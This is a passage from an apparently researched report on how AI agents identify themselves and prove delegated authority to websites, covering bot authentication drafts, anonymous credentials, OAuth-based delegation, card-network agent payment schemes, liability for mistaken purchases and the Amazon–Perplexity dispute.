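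Records would put newcomers at the same disadvantage that Friedman and Resnick described, and it would grow as established operators accumulated longer histories. Mark Nottingham warned that bots could become concentrated in a few companies as reputations built up.

Eric Rescorla worried that if sites come to expect bots to identify themselves, people who browse anonymously may face more suspicion too. He wanted the group to work on protecting sites from heavy traffic instead of telling particular bots apart.

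John Levine compared the problem to spam. Email reputation is still imperfect after three decades of development, and Levine advised the group to study that history's bad ideas as well as its good ones. The history also supports Nottingham's warning, because a few large mailbox providers came to set the conditions for almost everyone who sends bulk mail.

Thibault Meunier, who co-wrote the protocol, conceded that the proposal had jumped to a solution. Meunier said it was also meant to give bots fair access to the internet, since their traffic looks different from people's. David Schinazi, a co-chair of the group, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with its charter, and said the chairs should perhaps have held another preparatory meeting.

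### The EFF's criticism and the case for open lists

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, made a broader criticism in June 2026. It accepted that AI bots can overload sites and even knock them offline, and it supported protecting sites from them. But it objected to cryptographic identification on the grounds that this would make it easier for a site to block competitors, dissidents or anyone who had not paid. Sites that admitted only bots on an approved list could charge for a place on it, which researchers, archivists and startups might not be able to afford. The EFF argued that site owners would gain a veto over investigations of discrimination and tools for people with disabilities.

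Meunier and Guerreiro had set out the main defence eight months earlier, in Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025). They argued that anyone can publish a registry and that sites can choose among competing curators, much as they do with public lists of IP addresses. They also described a key as a pseudonym, because it need not reveal the operator's real name. By default, a site would admit everyone, and would slow an agent down or contact its operator only if the agent sent too many requests.

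This rebuts the claim that the protocol requires a central gatekeeper, but it doesn't show that sites will use the protocol the way its designers prefer. A small archive could publish its key for free, and most protected sites might still follow Cloudflare's list.

Current evidence only partly supports the EFF's prediction. Sites can already block bots without signatures, but only 5.7% refused the unknown research bot in Chen and colleagues' tests, so few yet limit access to an approved list. Signatures would make such a policy more practical, because a site could turn away other bots without losing the ones it wanted. An archivist would be worse off if sites began to refuse bots for lacking a signature, which the protocol allows.

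### Limiting requests without learning names

Rescorla went on to help write an alternative. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, describe a system in which a shop can learn that an agent belongs to an approved group, but not which member of the group it is. For a shop that allows each agent 1,000 requests a day, it would work as follows:

1. The operator registers with an anchor, an organisation that checks applicants against a published policy. The anchor might require a registered company or a payment of $100. It then gives the operator a signed endorsement.
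2. On its first visit to the shop, the agent proves that it holds a valid endorsement from that anchor. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, so the shop never sees the endorsement itself.
3. The proof includes a code tied to the endorsement, the shop's domain and the current day. If the agent tries to use the same endorsement again that day, the code is the same and the shop refuses. The code is different at every other shop, so shops cannot use it to link the agent's visits.
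4. The shop issues the agent an anonymous credential that is good for 1,000 requests.
5. The agent uses the credential with each request. The shop can tell that the allowance has not run out, but not which requests came from the same agent.

A separate company, called a moderator, can do the shop's part. Zero-knowledge proofs of this kind take a lot of computing, so the agent makes one at the start and then uses the credential, which takes less.

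The limit is only as strong as the anchor's admission policy. An operator that wants to send the shop 50,000 requests a day needs 50 endorsements, which cost $5,000 at $100 each but only $50 at $1 each. Two operators that visit different shops can also exceed their limits by lending each other their unused allowances.

Anonymous credentials would not fully solve Gillmor's problem. The shop could not single out the Consumer Reports bot, but if the anchor endorsed only bots, the shop could still show all of them a different price. The bot would blend in with ordinary customers only if people used credentials from the same anchor, or if the shop could not tell which anchor a credential came from.

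The design does not remove gatekeepers either. Agents would need endorsements that most sites accept, which is easiest if there are only a few anchors. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that a large network company could run its own anchor. It could refuse to register an operator, but it could not recognise the operator's agents once it had endorsed them. The draft is at an early stage and says it has not had significant security analysis. It also says that the code in step 3, as the underlying protocol currently defines it, may not include the shop's identity, which could prevent an agent from using one endorsement at several shops.

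### Mozilla and Cloudflare's joint project

Browser makers are working on a similar system for people as well as agents. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced PACT (Private Access Control Tokens) with the teams behind Chrome, Firefox and Edge. According to TechSpot (2026), a token would indicate to a site that it should probably welcome a visitor, without revealing who the visitor was, which other sites they had used or who had vouched for them. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports that the project is meant to let authorised agents in, rather than to block all automation.

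Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that bots do harm mainly because they operate at scale, so a site may only need to know that a visitor is staying within a reasonable limit. A company that already has a relationship with the visitor could vouch for them. For example, many sites block all traffic from VPNs, services that hide a user's IP address. If a VPN company vouched for each of its subscribers, a site could limit each one separately instead of blocking them all.

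Apple already offers something similar, but its tokens rely on the device to prove it is genuine Apple hardware. Mozilla opposes that approach because it lets a few hardware and software makers decide which devices can use the web. Mozilla wants any site to be able to vouch for its users, and other sites to choose which endorsements to trust.

That openness conflicts with the need to make new identities hard to obtain. If any site can vouch for bots, an abuser can set up a site to vouch for its own, so other sites have to decide which sites to trust. Cloudflare has called this a trilemma, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), because a system for limiting requests can have at most two of the three properties of decentralization, anonymity and accountability. Web Bot Auth gives up anonymity, and relying on a few strict anchors makes a system much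 less decentralized.

Cloudflare's part in PACT raises the gatekeeper question again. Search Engine Journal expects the company to gain more control over the infrastructure that agents depend on. Cloudflare has itself warned that once sites can check anonymous proofs, they may demand proof of more things. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* gives the example of a site that requires visitors to prove they have a Google account.

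### What accountability is lost

Anonymity prevents a shop from banning one bad operator. Suppose 400 operators use the same anchor and one of them starts trying stolen passwords. The shop can refuse everyone the anchor endorses or keep accepting all 400. Complaining to the anchor does not help, because the anchor cannot tell which operator's agent sent the requests either. The attack is also harder to notice, since the credentials do not show that the attempts came from the same source. The shop can still look for patterns in IP addresses and browser fingerprints, but those methods have the same weaknesses as before.

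Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their system cannot support lists of banned or favoured bots, audits of a bot's behaviour or a reputation for each operator. They consider this a reasonable trade-off for preventing sites from discriminating against individual bots.

That drawback matters little to a publisher whose main concern is an agent that fetches too many pages, but much more to the shop that sold the $180 shoes. An agent can place a bad order with a handful of requests, well within any limit, and the shop could not learn from an anonymous credential who ran the agent or whether the customer had agreed to the price.

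## Delegation credentials: proving for whom an agent acts

A delegation credential is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to do. People already use simple ones when they let an app read their calendar without giving it their password. These work well when one company's app visits one site. But an agent may hand part of a job to another company's agent, which can reach the site without proof of who the user is or how much she agreed to spend. Several groups are working on this problem, but by early December 2026 no IETF proposal written for agents had become a standard.

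### Research origins

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID that others could use to look up information about it. They thought IDs were most justified for systems that could have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also led by Chan, described IDs as part of a wider set of shared tools for attributing agents' actions to people or companies, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and undoing harm.

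*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes how a user could grant authority to an agent. The design uses three tokens, which are short digital records that the issuer signs. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, refers to the first two and sets out what the agent may do.

Companies have since built parts of these designs. Web Bot Auth gives an ID to operators but usually not to each running agent. In April 2026, Vouched, the company that donated KYA-OS, demonstrated delegation credentials and audit trails to a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group (W3C minutes, 2026). OAuth, on which South and colleagues based their design, is still the most widely used method of delegation.

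### How OAuth delegates access

Anyone who has used one service to sign in to another has probably used OAuth, as Flanagan (2026) notes in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. Suppose Maya wants her assistant to book rooms through her account with a hotel chain:

1. The assistant sends Maya to the chain's authorization server, which handles permissions.
2. Maya logs in there and approves the request, so the assistant never sees her password.
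3. The server gives the assistant an access token that identifies her account, the assistant and a "scope", such as permission to make bookings.
4. The assistant sends the token with each request, and the chain checks that it is valid and covers the request.

The assistant normally has to register with each authorization server in advance. Hardt (2026) points out in *AAuth Protocol* that an identifier issued by Google isn't valid at GitHub. Advance registration suits an app that always uses the same few services, but an agent may discover a hotel halfway through a task and not be registered with its server.

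A scope is also only a label, so it can't include a spending limit. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry details such as a maximum price, but both sides must agree on a format for each kind of request. Hardt thinks this can work for a single service but not across many unrelated ones.

### One trip, two agents and a hotel

Suppose Maya asks the assistant to book a flight and a hotel for no more than $900 in total. The assistant buys a flight for $400 and hands the hotel search to an agent run by another company, Rooms.

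Token exchange, an OAuth extension from 2020, can keep Maya's name attached to the job. Rooms sends the token it received from the assistant, along with its own credential, to an authorization server that the hotel trusts. The server returns a new token for use at the hotel. If everyone also agrees on a format for spending limits, the parties end up with the following:

| Party | What it holds | What that establishes |
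|---|---|---|
| Maya | Her login at the authorization server | She can approve or withdraw permission |
| Assistant | First token | It may book travel for Maya, up to $900 |
| Rooms | Second token | It may book a hotel for Maya, up to $500, and got the job from the assistant |
| Hotel | The server's public key and a copy of the second token | The server approved a booking for Maya of up to $500 |

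The hotel can check the server's signature, the expiry time and the price. It relies on the server for everything else, including whether Maya agreed. Under the token-exchange standard, the hotel can see that the assistant was involved earlier but must base its decision only on Maya and Rooms.

The hotel also can't check that the server lowered the limit correctly. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an IETF draft, calls this a common weakness, because often only the issuer's policy stops a later agent from getting more authority than an earlier one. If the server copied the $900 limit into the second token, Rooms could book a $700 room and pass all the hotel's checks, even though the trip would cost $1,100.

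Even a correct $500 limit can fail to control total spending. If Rooms books a $450 room at each of two hotels, both bookings are valid, but Maya's trip costs $1,300. To enforce a total, either one party has to see every booking or the payment method has to decline charges that would take the total above $900. Card networks are developing payment mandates partly for this second purpose.

Maya's identity or her limit can also disappear before the request reaches the hotel:

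- Rooms could forward the assistant's token instead of getting its own. Many OAuth tokens work for whoever holds them, so the hotel would not know that Rooms was involved, and Rooms could spend the full $900.
- Rooms could book through its own business account. The hotel would know whom to bill but not that Maya had set a limit.
- The assistant could put the limit only in its written instructions to Rooms. The hotel would never see it.
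- One company in the chain could use a browser cookie or a fixed password for software instead of OAuth. Sweeney (2026) asked the IETF for guidance on how to preserve a delegation chain in this case.

All of this assumes that the hotel trusts the authorization server. When two companies' agents interact for the first time, the companies usually haven't agreed on whose tokens to accept.

### Hardt's AAuth

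Two unrelated IETF drafts, both called AAuth, approach the problem differently. The longer one, by Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, adds a "person server", a service that Maya chooses to represent her. Every agent signs its requests with its own key, so a thief can't use a stolen token without that key.

Maya's trip would work like this:

1. The assistant writes a "mission", a plain description of the job that includes the $900 limit, and Maya approves it through her person server.
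2. The assistant calls Rooms with a token from the person server.
3. Rooms shows that token to the person server as evidence that it is working for Maya. It gets back a person token, which identifies her to the hotel by a code.
4. Rooms presents the person token to the hotel, which replies with a signed statement of the access Rooms needs.
5. Rooms takes the statement to the person server. The server compares it with the mission and the record of earlier requests, and can ask Maya if it is unsure.
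6. If the server approves, it issues an authorization token, which Rooms uses to make the booking.

The person server handles both the flight and the hotel, so it can keep a running total, which the hotel cannot. It could refuse the $700 room if someone tells it the price. The hotel would still not see the $900 limit, because it receives only a hash of the mission (a short code computed from the text) and has to trust the person server's decision.

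Hardt argues that only the person server knows enough to judge a request. Fixed rules can't determine, for example, whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. This is a good argument for letting the person server interpret vague instructions, but Maya's limit is a number, so a hotel could easily check a price against it.

Hardt also disagrees with *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* that each step should only narrow the agent's authority. A booking service may need a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the user nor the first agent could do directly. Hardt therefore lets a later agent have powers an earlier one lacked, and relies on the person server to refuse anything outside the mission. A person server with lax checks could let Rooms overspend, and an attacker who took one over could affect every agent it manages.

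In this arrangement, the hotel's tokens don't identify the agent or its operator. Hardt left out these identities so that sites couldn't favour particular companies' agents, which partly addresses the worry about gatekeepers. But if Rooms keeps making bad bookings, the hotel can't ban it by name. The hotel can refuse Maya, her organisation if the token names one, or everyone who uses her person server. A hotel that wants to identify the agent can use one of AAuth's simpler modes, in which the hotel handles permission itself.

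### The other AAuth and AIMS

The second AAuth, Rosenberg and White's *AAuth* (2025), is a smaller addition to OAuth for people who reach an agent by phone or text message and can't easily visit a login page. The agent collects identifying details during the conversation and uses them to get a token. If Maya phoned the assistant, it could use this method to connect to her hotel account, but the account's owner would have to trust that the agent had heard her correctly and that the caller was really Maya.

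The AI Identity Management System (AIMS) is a guide to combining existing standards. It is hosted by the IETF's WIMSE group, which works on identities for workloads, or running pieces of software. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the 2026 draft that introduced AIMS, treats agents as workloads. It was written by Kasselman, Lombardo and four colleagues, whose employers include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft began, calls the problem an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. At a WIMSE meeting in June, the draft's presenters criticised the tendency to invent new protocols for AI, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026).

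Hardt objects that workload identities operate within a single company's systems. The assistant's operator could use them to tell its own agents apart, but a hotel would have no reason to trust them. AIMS relies partly on OAuth to fill this gap. According to the IETF's notes from its July meeting, Brian Campbell, who co-wrote the draft, described OAuth as the tool for use between trust domains and WIMSE as the tool for use within one. This division is clear, but it leaves OAuth's problems with registration and spending limits unsolved.

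### MCP, A2A and the OpenID Foundation

Two protocols that companies already use for agents cover only one connection at a time. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Its 2025 authorization rules use OAuth and forbid a server from passing on a token it received from a client. If Rooms followed these rules, it could not forward the assistant's token to the hotel. It would need a second token, but MCP does not define how to include Maya's limit in that token.

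Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, lets agents from different companies give each other tasks. Each agent publishes a card that lists the login methods it accepts. The assistant could use A2A to send Rooms the hotel search, but it would have to get its credentials outside the protocol, which has no standard delegation token.

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. The maintainers can therefore change the protocols' authorization rules without the IETF's approval, even though those rules draw on the IETF's OAuth standards.

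The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, the sign-in system built on OAuth. Its *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), with South as lead editor, recommended tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that agents don't have to impersonate their users. Flanagan reports in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026) that Hardt's AAuth is now an input to the foundation's work.

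| Proposal | Approach | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardt's AAuth | New protocol with a person server | Individual IETF draft, last revised in September |
| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | OAuth extension for phone and text | Individual IETF draft that expired in April |
| AIMS | Guide to combining existing standards | The draft's name, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, indicates that the WIMSE group has adopted it |
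| MCP authorization | OAuth between an AI application and a tool | Published and in use |
| A2A | Agents list the login methods they accept | Published and in use |

### Traceability at the IETF's November meeting

At the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session on whether an OAuth identifier should name a piece of software or one running copy of it. If every copy of the assistant shares an identifier, the hotel can't use it to tell Maya's assistant from anyone else's.

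Another session, AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), was about how to reconstruct what happened after something goes wrong. Suppose Maya finds a $700 hotel charge. The assistant's operator, Rooms, the authorization server and the hotel each have part of the record. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes linking such records so an investigator can follow every step from the user's intent to the action, including each decision to grant permission.

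The IETF declined an earlier request for the session in July, according to the history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). The November session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to explore whether a topic needs a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and allotted half an hour to the proposed group's scope and charter. Such a meeting cannot adopt a standard, and a new working group needs separate approval from the IETF's leadership.

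### Dividing the work or competing

Duende's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the OAuth group alone. Anyone can submit an individual draft, so the number reflects interest rather than how many standards are likely to result.

The standards bodies try to divide the work. The IETF's charter text for OAuth commits the group to coordinating with WIMSE to avoid duplication. According to IETF minutes (2026), members sorting through the agent drafts in June asked whether WIMSE could handle agent identities and a separate proposed group could handle discovery. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect.

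The drafts also overlap with one another. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also combines existing OAuth extensions for agents, and it shares an author, Aaron Parecki, with the AIMS draft. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a draft from Huawei, addresses some of the same topics. In the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), a reviewer of the AUDIT proposal saw "quite a lot of overlap" with WIMSE, OAuth and other work.

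Some of these efforts could merge, but Hardt and AIMS differ on whether agents need a new protocol. If operators split between the two approaches, sites may have to support both. In the earlier two-sided example, checking one kind of credential cost a site $3,000 a year and earned it $500 for each operator that used it. If eight operators use the same kind, the site gains $1,000. If the eight split evenly between two incompatible kinds, each kind brings in $2,000 and costs $3,000, so the site has no reason to support either.

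Hardt responds by making each step worthwhile on its own. A site can start by checking agents' signatures, with no advance registration, and add person servers later. That could attract early users, but they might stop at signatures, and the hotel could not tell from those whom the agent was acting for.

### How credentials could track people

A credential that gives a hotel more detail about Maya's instructions also makes it easier to profile her. Flanagan points out that an agent's instructions can reveal a person's goals and limits, much more than a record of visits to airline websites would.

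Even a simple spending limit can work against the user. If the hotel can verify that Rooms may spend $500, it also knows that Maya would probably pay $500 for a $380 room. Hardt's design avoids this by keeping the limit at the person server. The design also hides the assistant's part in the booking from the hotel. Previous versions of the draft included the chain of agents in the token, but Hardt removed it because the hotel had no relationship with the earlier agents in the chain and did not need to know about them.

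The person server should give each site a different code for Maya, so that the airline and the hotel can't match her by comparing codes. Hardt acknowledges that sites can compare keys instead, because an agent signs with the same key everywhere. The mission's hash is also the same at every site that receives it, which could link Maya's flight to her hotel. If she travels for work, her token may also name her employer. Hardt included that field so that a site could block an organisation whose agents misbehave.

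The person server sees every authorization request that goes through it. Maya can choose a provider she trusts and switch later, but whichever one she uses will know a great deal about her.

Another option is selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a credential reveal some fields and hide others. Rooms could then prove that it had permission to book a room without revealing Maya's name. The OAuth group has been working on a credential format that supports this. The hotel would still need a name for the reservation, but a site that only answers a search would not.

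Hiding information can make disputes harder to settle. Agents' keys are short-lived, and once an operator stops publishing one, the hotel can't look it up to check an old signature. Hardt advises sites that need lasting evidence to save the signed request, the key and a trusted timestamp when they first check the request. If Maya disputes the $700 charge months later, those records could show what the hotel received, but they would also preserve the keys that let companies link her activities.

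## Payment networks and liability for agents' purchases

When an agent pays by card, the shop and the banks have already agreed to follow one network's rules. Visa or Mastercard can therefore require proof of an agent's identity by changing those rules, without persuading thousands of companies to adopt a standard. Both now run schemes for agent payments, as do Google and a partnership of OpenAI and Stripe. The networks have not yet settled who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing by mistake.

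### Contracts and chargebacks

Most card payments involve a customer, the bank that issued her card (the issuer), a merchant, and the bank or payment company that serves the merchant (the acquirer). Visa applies its rules to issuers, acquirers and merchants, and each merchant also has an agreement with its acquirer.

Disputes give all of them a reason to want evidence. If the customer objects to the $180 running shoes, her bank can reverse the charge (a chargeback) and recover the money from the shop through the acquirer. The shop can contest this, but needs proof of what she authorised. Suresh writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that without a signed record, a dispute becomes "a coin flip" in which issuers tend to favour the cardholder. Suresh works for Worldpay, a payment processor that sells agent detection to merchants.

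*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that Visa had added provisions on agents to its public rulebook by April 2026. A company that lets users buy through agents must register with Visa, verify each user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions and keep records, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). Mastercard's public rules did not mention agents, which the company governs through its product programmes instead.

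### The four schemes

| Scheme | Main credential | What it shows or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Signed web request | Visa has approved the agent |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Signed web request and "agentic token" | Mastercard has registered the agent, which can pay only with its token |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Signed mandates | What the user allowed the agent to buy and spend |
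| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | Shared Payment Token | The payment is for one merchant and one cart total |

Visa and Mastercard both reuse Web Bot Auth. Under Visa's protocol, the shop or its content delivery network checks the agent's signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, as VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains. The registry provides the vetting that Web Bot Auth leaves to others. Visa's protocol also protects better against copied signatures. The sample request in Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* has a signature that covers the page's path, expires after an hour and includes a nonce, a single-use value that Web Bot Auth makes optional.

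Mastercard tries to let shops accept agents' purchases without any new programming. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025), by Mastercard's digital chief, explains that a shop's content delivery network can check the agent's signature, and the agent can then enter its token in the ordinary card form. In the earlier adoption model, this brings a shop's cost of joining, c, close to zero.

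OpenAI and Stripe's protocol powers Instant Checkout in ChatGPT. *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that Stripe issues a token, so the buyer's card details never reach the agent platform. The shop still takes the order and delivers the goods.

### One pair of shoes under AP2

AP2 records the user's permission in more detail. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be "open", which sets limits for a future purchase, or "closed", which approves one particular order. Older descriptions, such as PayPal's, use the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

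Suppose the woman asks for running shoes under $100 and then goes to work. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate that contain her limits, the agent's public key and a short expiry time.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software instead of an AI model, shows her the limits. She approves and signs both mandates.
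3. The agent finds a pair for $85. The shop sends it a signed record of the order.
4. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain a hash of the shop's record, so they do not work for any other order.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies her payment details. The provider checks the signatures and limits, then returns a payment credential.
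6. The agent sends that credential to the shop with the open and closed Checkout Mandates. The shop checks the signatures, confirms that the hash matches the order it signed, and tests the order against each limit.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential is for this order and takes the payment. The shop and the processor then issue receipts.

If the agent had chosen the $180 pair, the order would have failed the shop's check in step 6, and the shop would have had to reject it. AP2 requires ordinary code to make these checks because the agent might be malicious.

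The shop learns her $100 limit only after it has committed to a price of $85. This partly protects her from the problem in the hotel example, where a hotel that knew the limit could raise its price. A dishonest shop could still reject the order and quote $99 when the agent tried again.

Monthly budgets are harder to enforce because each shop sees only its own order, as with Maya's two hotel bookings. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a $300 monthly limit on groceries, which could fail in the same way. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, has proposed "Intent Services" to keep a shared record of what the user authorised and how much of it the agent has used. AP2's current specification also does not cover delegation from one agent to another, so it would not fully cover Maya's trip, in which her assistant passed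 the hotel booking to another company's agent.

### How a liability shift changes a shop's choice

Card networks have used liability for fraud losses to spread security standards before. US cards long relied on magnetic stripes, which criminals could copy onto counterfeit cards. US card fraud losses had passed $16 billion by 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Chips are much harder to copy, but they require new cards and terminals. The issuer usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop, so the shop had little reason to buy a chip terminal.

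In October 2015 the networks shifted the loss from counterfeit cards to whichever side had not adopted chips. If a criminal copied the stripe of a chip card and used the copy at a shop without a chip terminal, the acquirer became liable and normally passed the loss on to the shop. If the shop had a chip terminal but the original card had no chip, the issuer bore the loss.

Suppose criminals use counterfeit cards to take $6,000 a year from a shop, and chip terminals would cost it $1,500 a year. Under the old rule, the issuers bear the $6,000, so the shop would spend $1,500 and save nothing. Under the new rule, the shop bears the losses on copies of chip cards. If these make up a share q of the fraud, and the terminals would prevent it, upgrading pays when

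6,000q > 1,500,

that is, when q exceeds 25%. A shop with only $1,000 of fraud would keep its old terminals even if every card had a chip.

Banks can issue chip cards without waiting for shops to upgrade. The chip helps prevent fraud at shops with new terminals and shifts fraud losses to shops without them, so the bank gains either way if the savings exceed the cost of the card. As more banks issue chips, q rises and more shops upgrade. This breaks the kind of deadlock in the earlier example, where agent operators and sites each waited for the other to adopt signatures.

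Chips do not protect online payments, because the shop never handles the card. For online payments, the networks offer 3-D Secure, which lets the issuer check the buyer before the payment goes through. The issuer generally bears any later fraud loss if it authenticates the buyer, while the shop generally bears the loss if it skips the check.

Agents often fail this check. As FBT Gibbons explains, the issuer can examine up to 150 pieces of information, including the buyer's location and typing. An agent in a data centre looks suspicious, so the issuer asks for further proof, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. The agent can't receive the code, so the payment fails. A shop that insists on 3-D Secure for protection may therefore lose the sale.

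The networks could use the same incentive for agents by protecting any shop that checked the agent's signature and the user's mandate. But according to Suresh, "No liability shift exists yet".

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Existing rules for card tokens handle theft reasonably well. If an agent authenticates correctly and pays with a properly issued token, the issuer generally bears the fraud loss. Liability is less settled when a legitimate agent makes a mistake, and in the United States it depends on how the agent paid.

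| What the agent did | Who is likely to bear the loss |
|---|---|
| Bought unwanted goods with a credit card | The shop, if the customer wins a dispute |
| Exceeded its instructions using a debit card or bank transfer | The customer |
| Made a mistake with an American Express card, as a registered agent | American Express covers the customer, but the shop's share is unclear |
| Paid through x402, a system for digital currency payments | The customer, because there are no chargebacks |

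Suppose the agent charges the $180 shoes to the woman's credit card. US law treats the payment as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* quotes a Visa rule that makes the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". She can still dispute the purchase if she did not accept the goods or they did not arrive as agreed. If her bank sides with her, the shop bears the loss in practice, even if it delivered what the agent ordered. A shop with too many chargebacks also risks penalties or losing its card processing.

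A consumer has less protection if her agent uses a debit card or bank transfer. According to Goodwin, the law presumes that she authorised the payment if she gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent exceeded her instructions. The Center for Data Innovation considers the law less clear and notes that neither Congress nor the executive branch has proposed updating the rules.

The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has committed to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents. Suresh notes that this protects the customer but does not settle what the shop must pay.

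The agent's operator may pay nothing, even though it had the most control over the mistake. Large merchants can use contracts to make operators bear such losses, but small shops rarely have the bargaining power. A customer can also claim against the operator, and the outcome would depend on her instructions, how the agent interpreted them and what records exist. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket meets every stated requirement but is probably useless. A signed mandate would prove what the passenger approved, but not whether the agent should have avoided such a short connection.

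### Work on a common standard

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys (a replacement for passwords), is trying to turn some of these schemes into a shared standard. In 2026 Google contributed AP2, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a compatible framework it developed with Google for recording what a user authorised. The alliance divided the work between two groups. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a new group on authenticating agents, and members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group.

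FIDO does not appear to have published a finished specification for agents by early December 2026. In September its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, said the main tasks were still ahead. These included letting shops and banks verify that an agent was acting for an authenticated person, and letting that person withdraw permission.

EMVCo's work is also at an early stage. It released its draft framework on 1 September and took public comments until the end of the month (EMVCo, 2026). It may later add ways to identify agents and mark payments involving them. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that EMVCo is collaborating with FIDO, and that Visa and Mastercard are working with Ant International to make their protocols compatible. Even so, PYMNTS (2026), in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, expects no single protocol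 to win. Shops could cope with several if their payment processors handled the differences.

### How far the schemes have spread

Agents already make real purchases through these schemes. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were buying from independent merchants in Europe. TinyFish counts more than 30 participating issuers but only four merchants. None of the four schemes appears to have published how many purchases agents make through it.

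Surveys suggest that many people are still reluctant to let agents pay. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let agents search for and compare products, but only 37% would let them authorise payments. In a survey by Worldpay, 45% were ready to let an agent complete a purchase, and 95% had at least one concern about such purchases. Half said fraud protection would increase their trust, so clearer rules on losses might help the schemes grow.

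### Agents that never pay

Payment rules have little effect on agents that only read or post, and few agent requests reach a checkout. Visa's protocol can also identify an agent browsing a shop's catalogue, but a news site with free articles has no sale to refuse. A forum can't use chargebacks to punish an operator whose agents post spam.

The schemes also favour companies that already control payments. An operator that Visa leaves off its registry may struggle to reach shops that rely on that registry, which raises the same concerns as Cloudflare's list of approved bots. Moving the work to FIDO gives other companies a say, but Visa and Mastercard members chair the payments group. Nawrocki observes that the donation also helps Google stay deeply involved in the field (*Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, 2026).

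Operators can avoid the card networks by using x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed. It lets an agent pay a site directly in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. The payment settles at once, and the customer has no standard right to reverse it. The card networks could not control whether her agent can pay, but if it bought the $180 shoes, she would have to rely on the shop or the operator to refund her.

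## Courts and governments: who can require agents to identify themselves

Visa can make agents prove their identity when they pay with its cards, but most agent requests don't involve a payment. No US federal law requires an agent to identify itself to the sites it visits. A site can put that requirement in its terms, and in November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its users, over such a rule. Amazon has so far failed to keep Comet out under hacking law and now relies more on contract law.

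### Amazon's demand that Comet name itself

The dispute began with an earlier Perplexity feature, "Buy with Pro", which in November 2024 placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself. Amazon's lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms.

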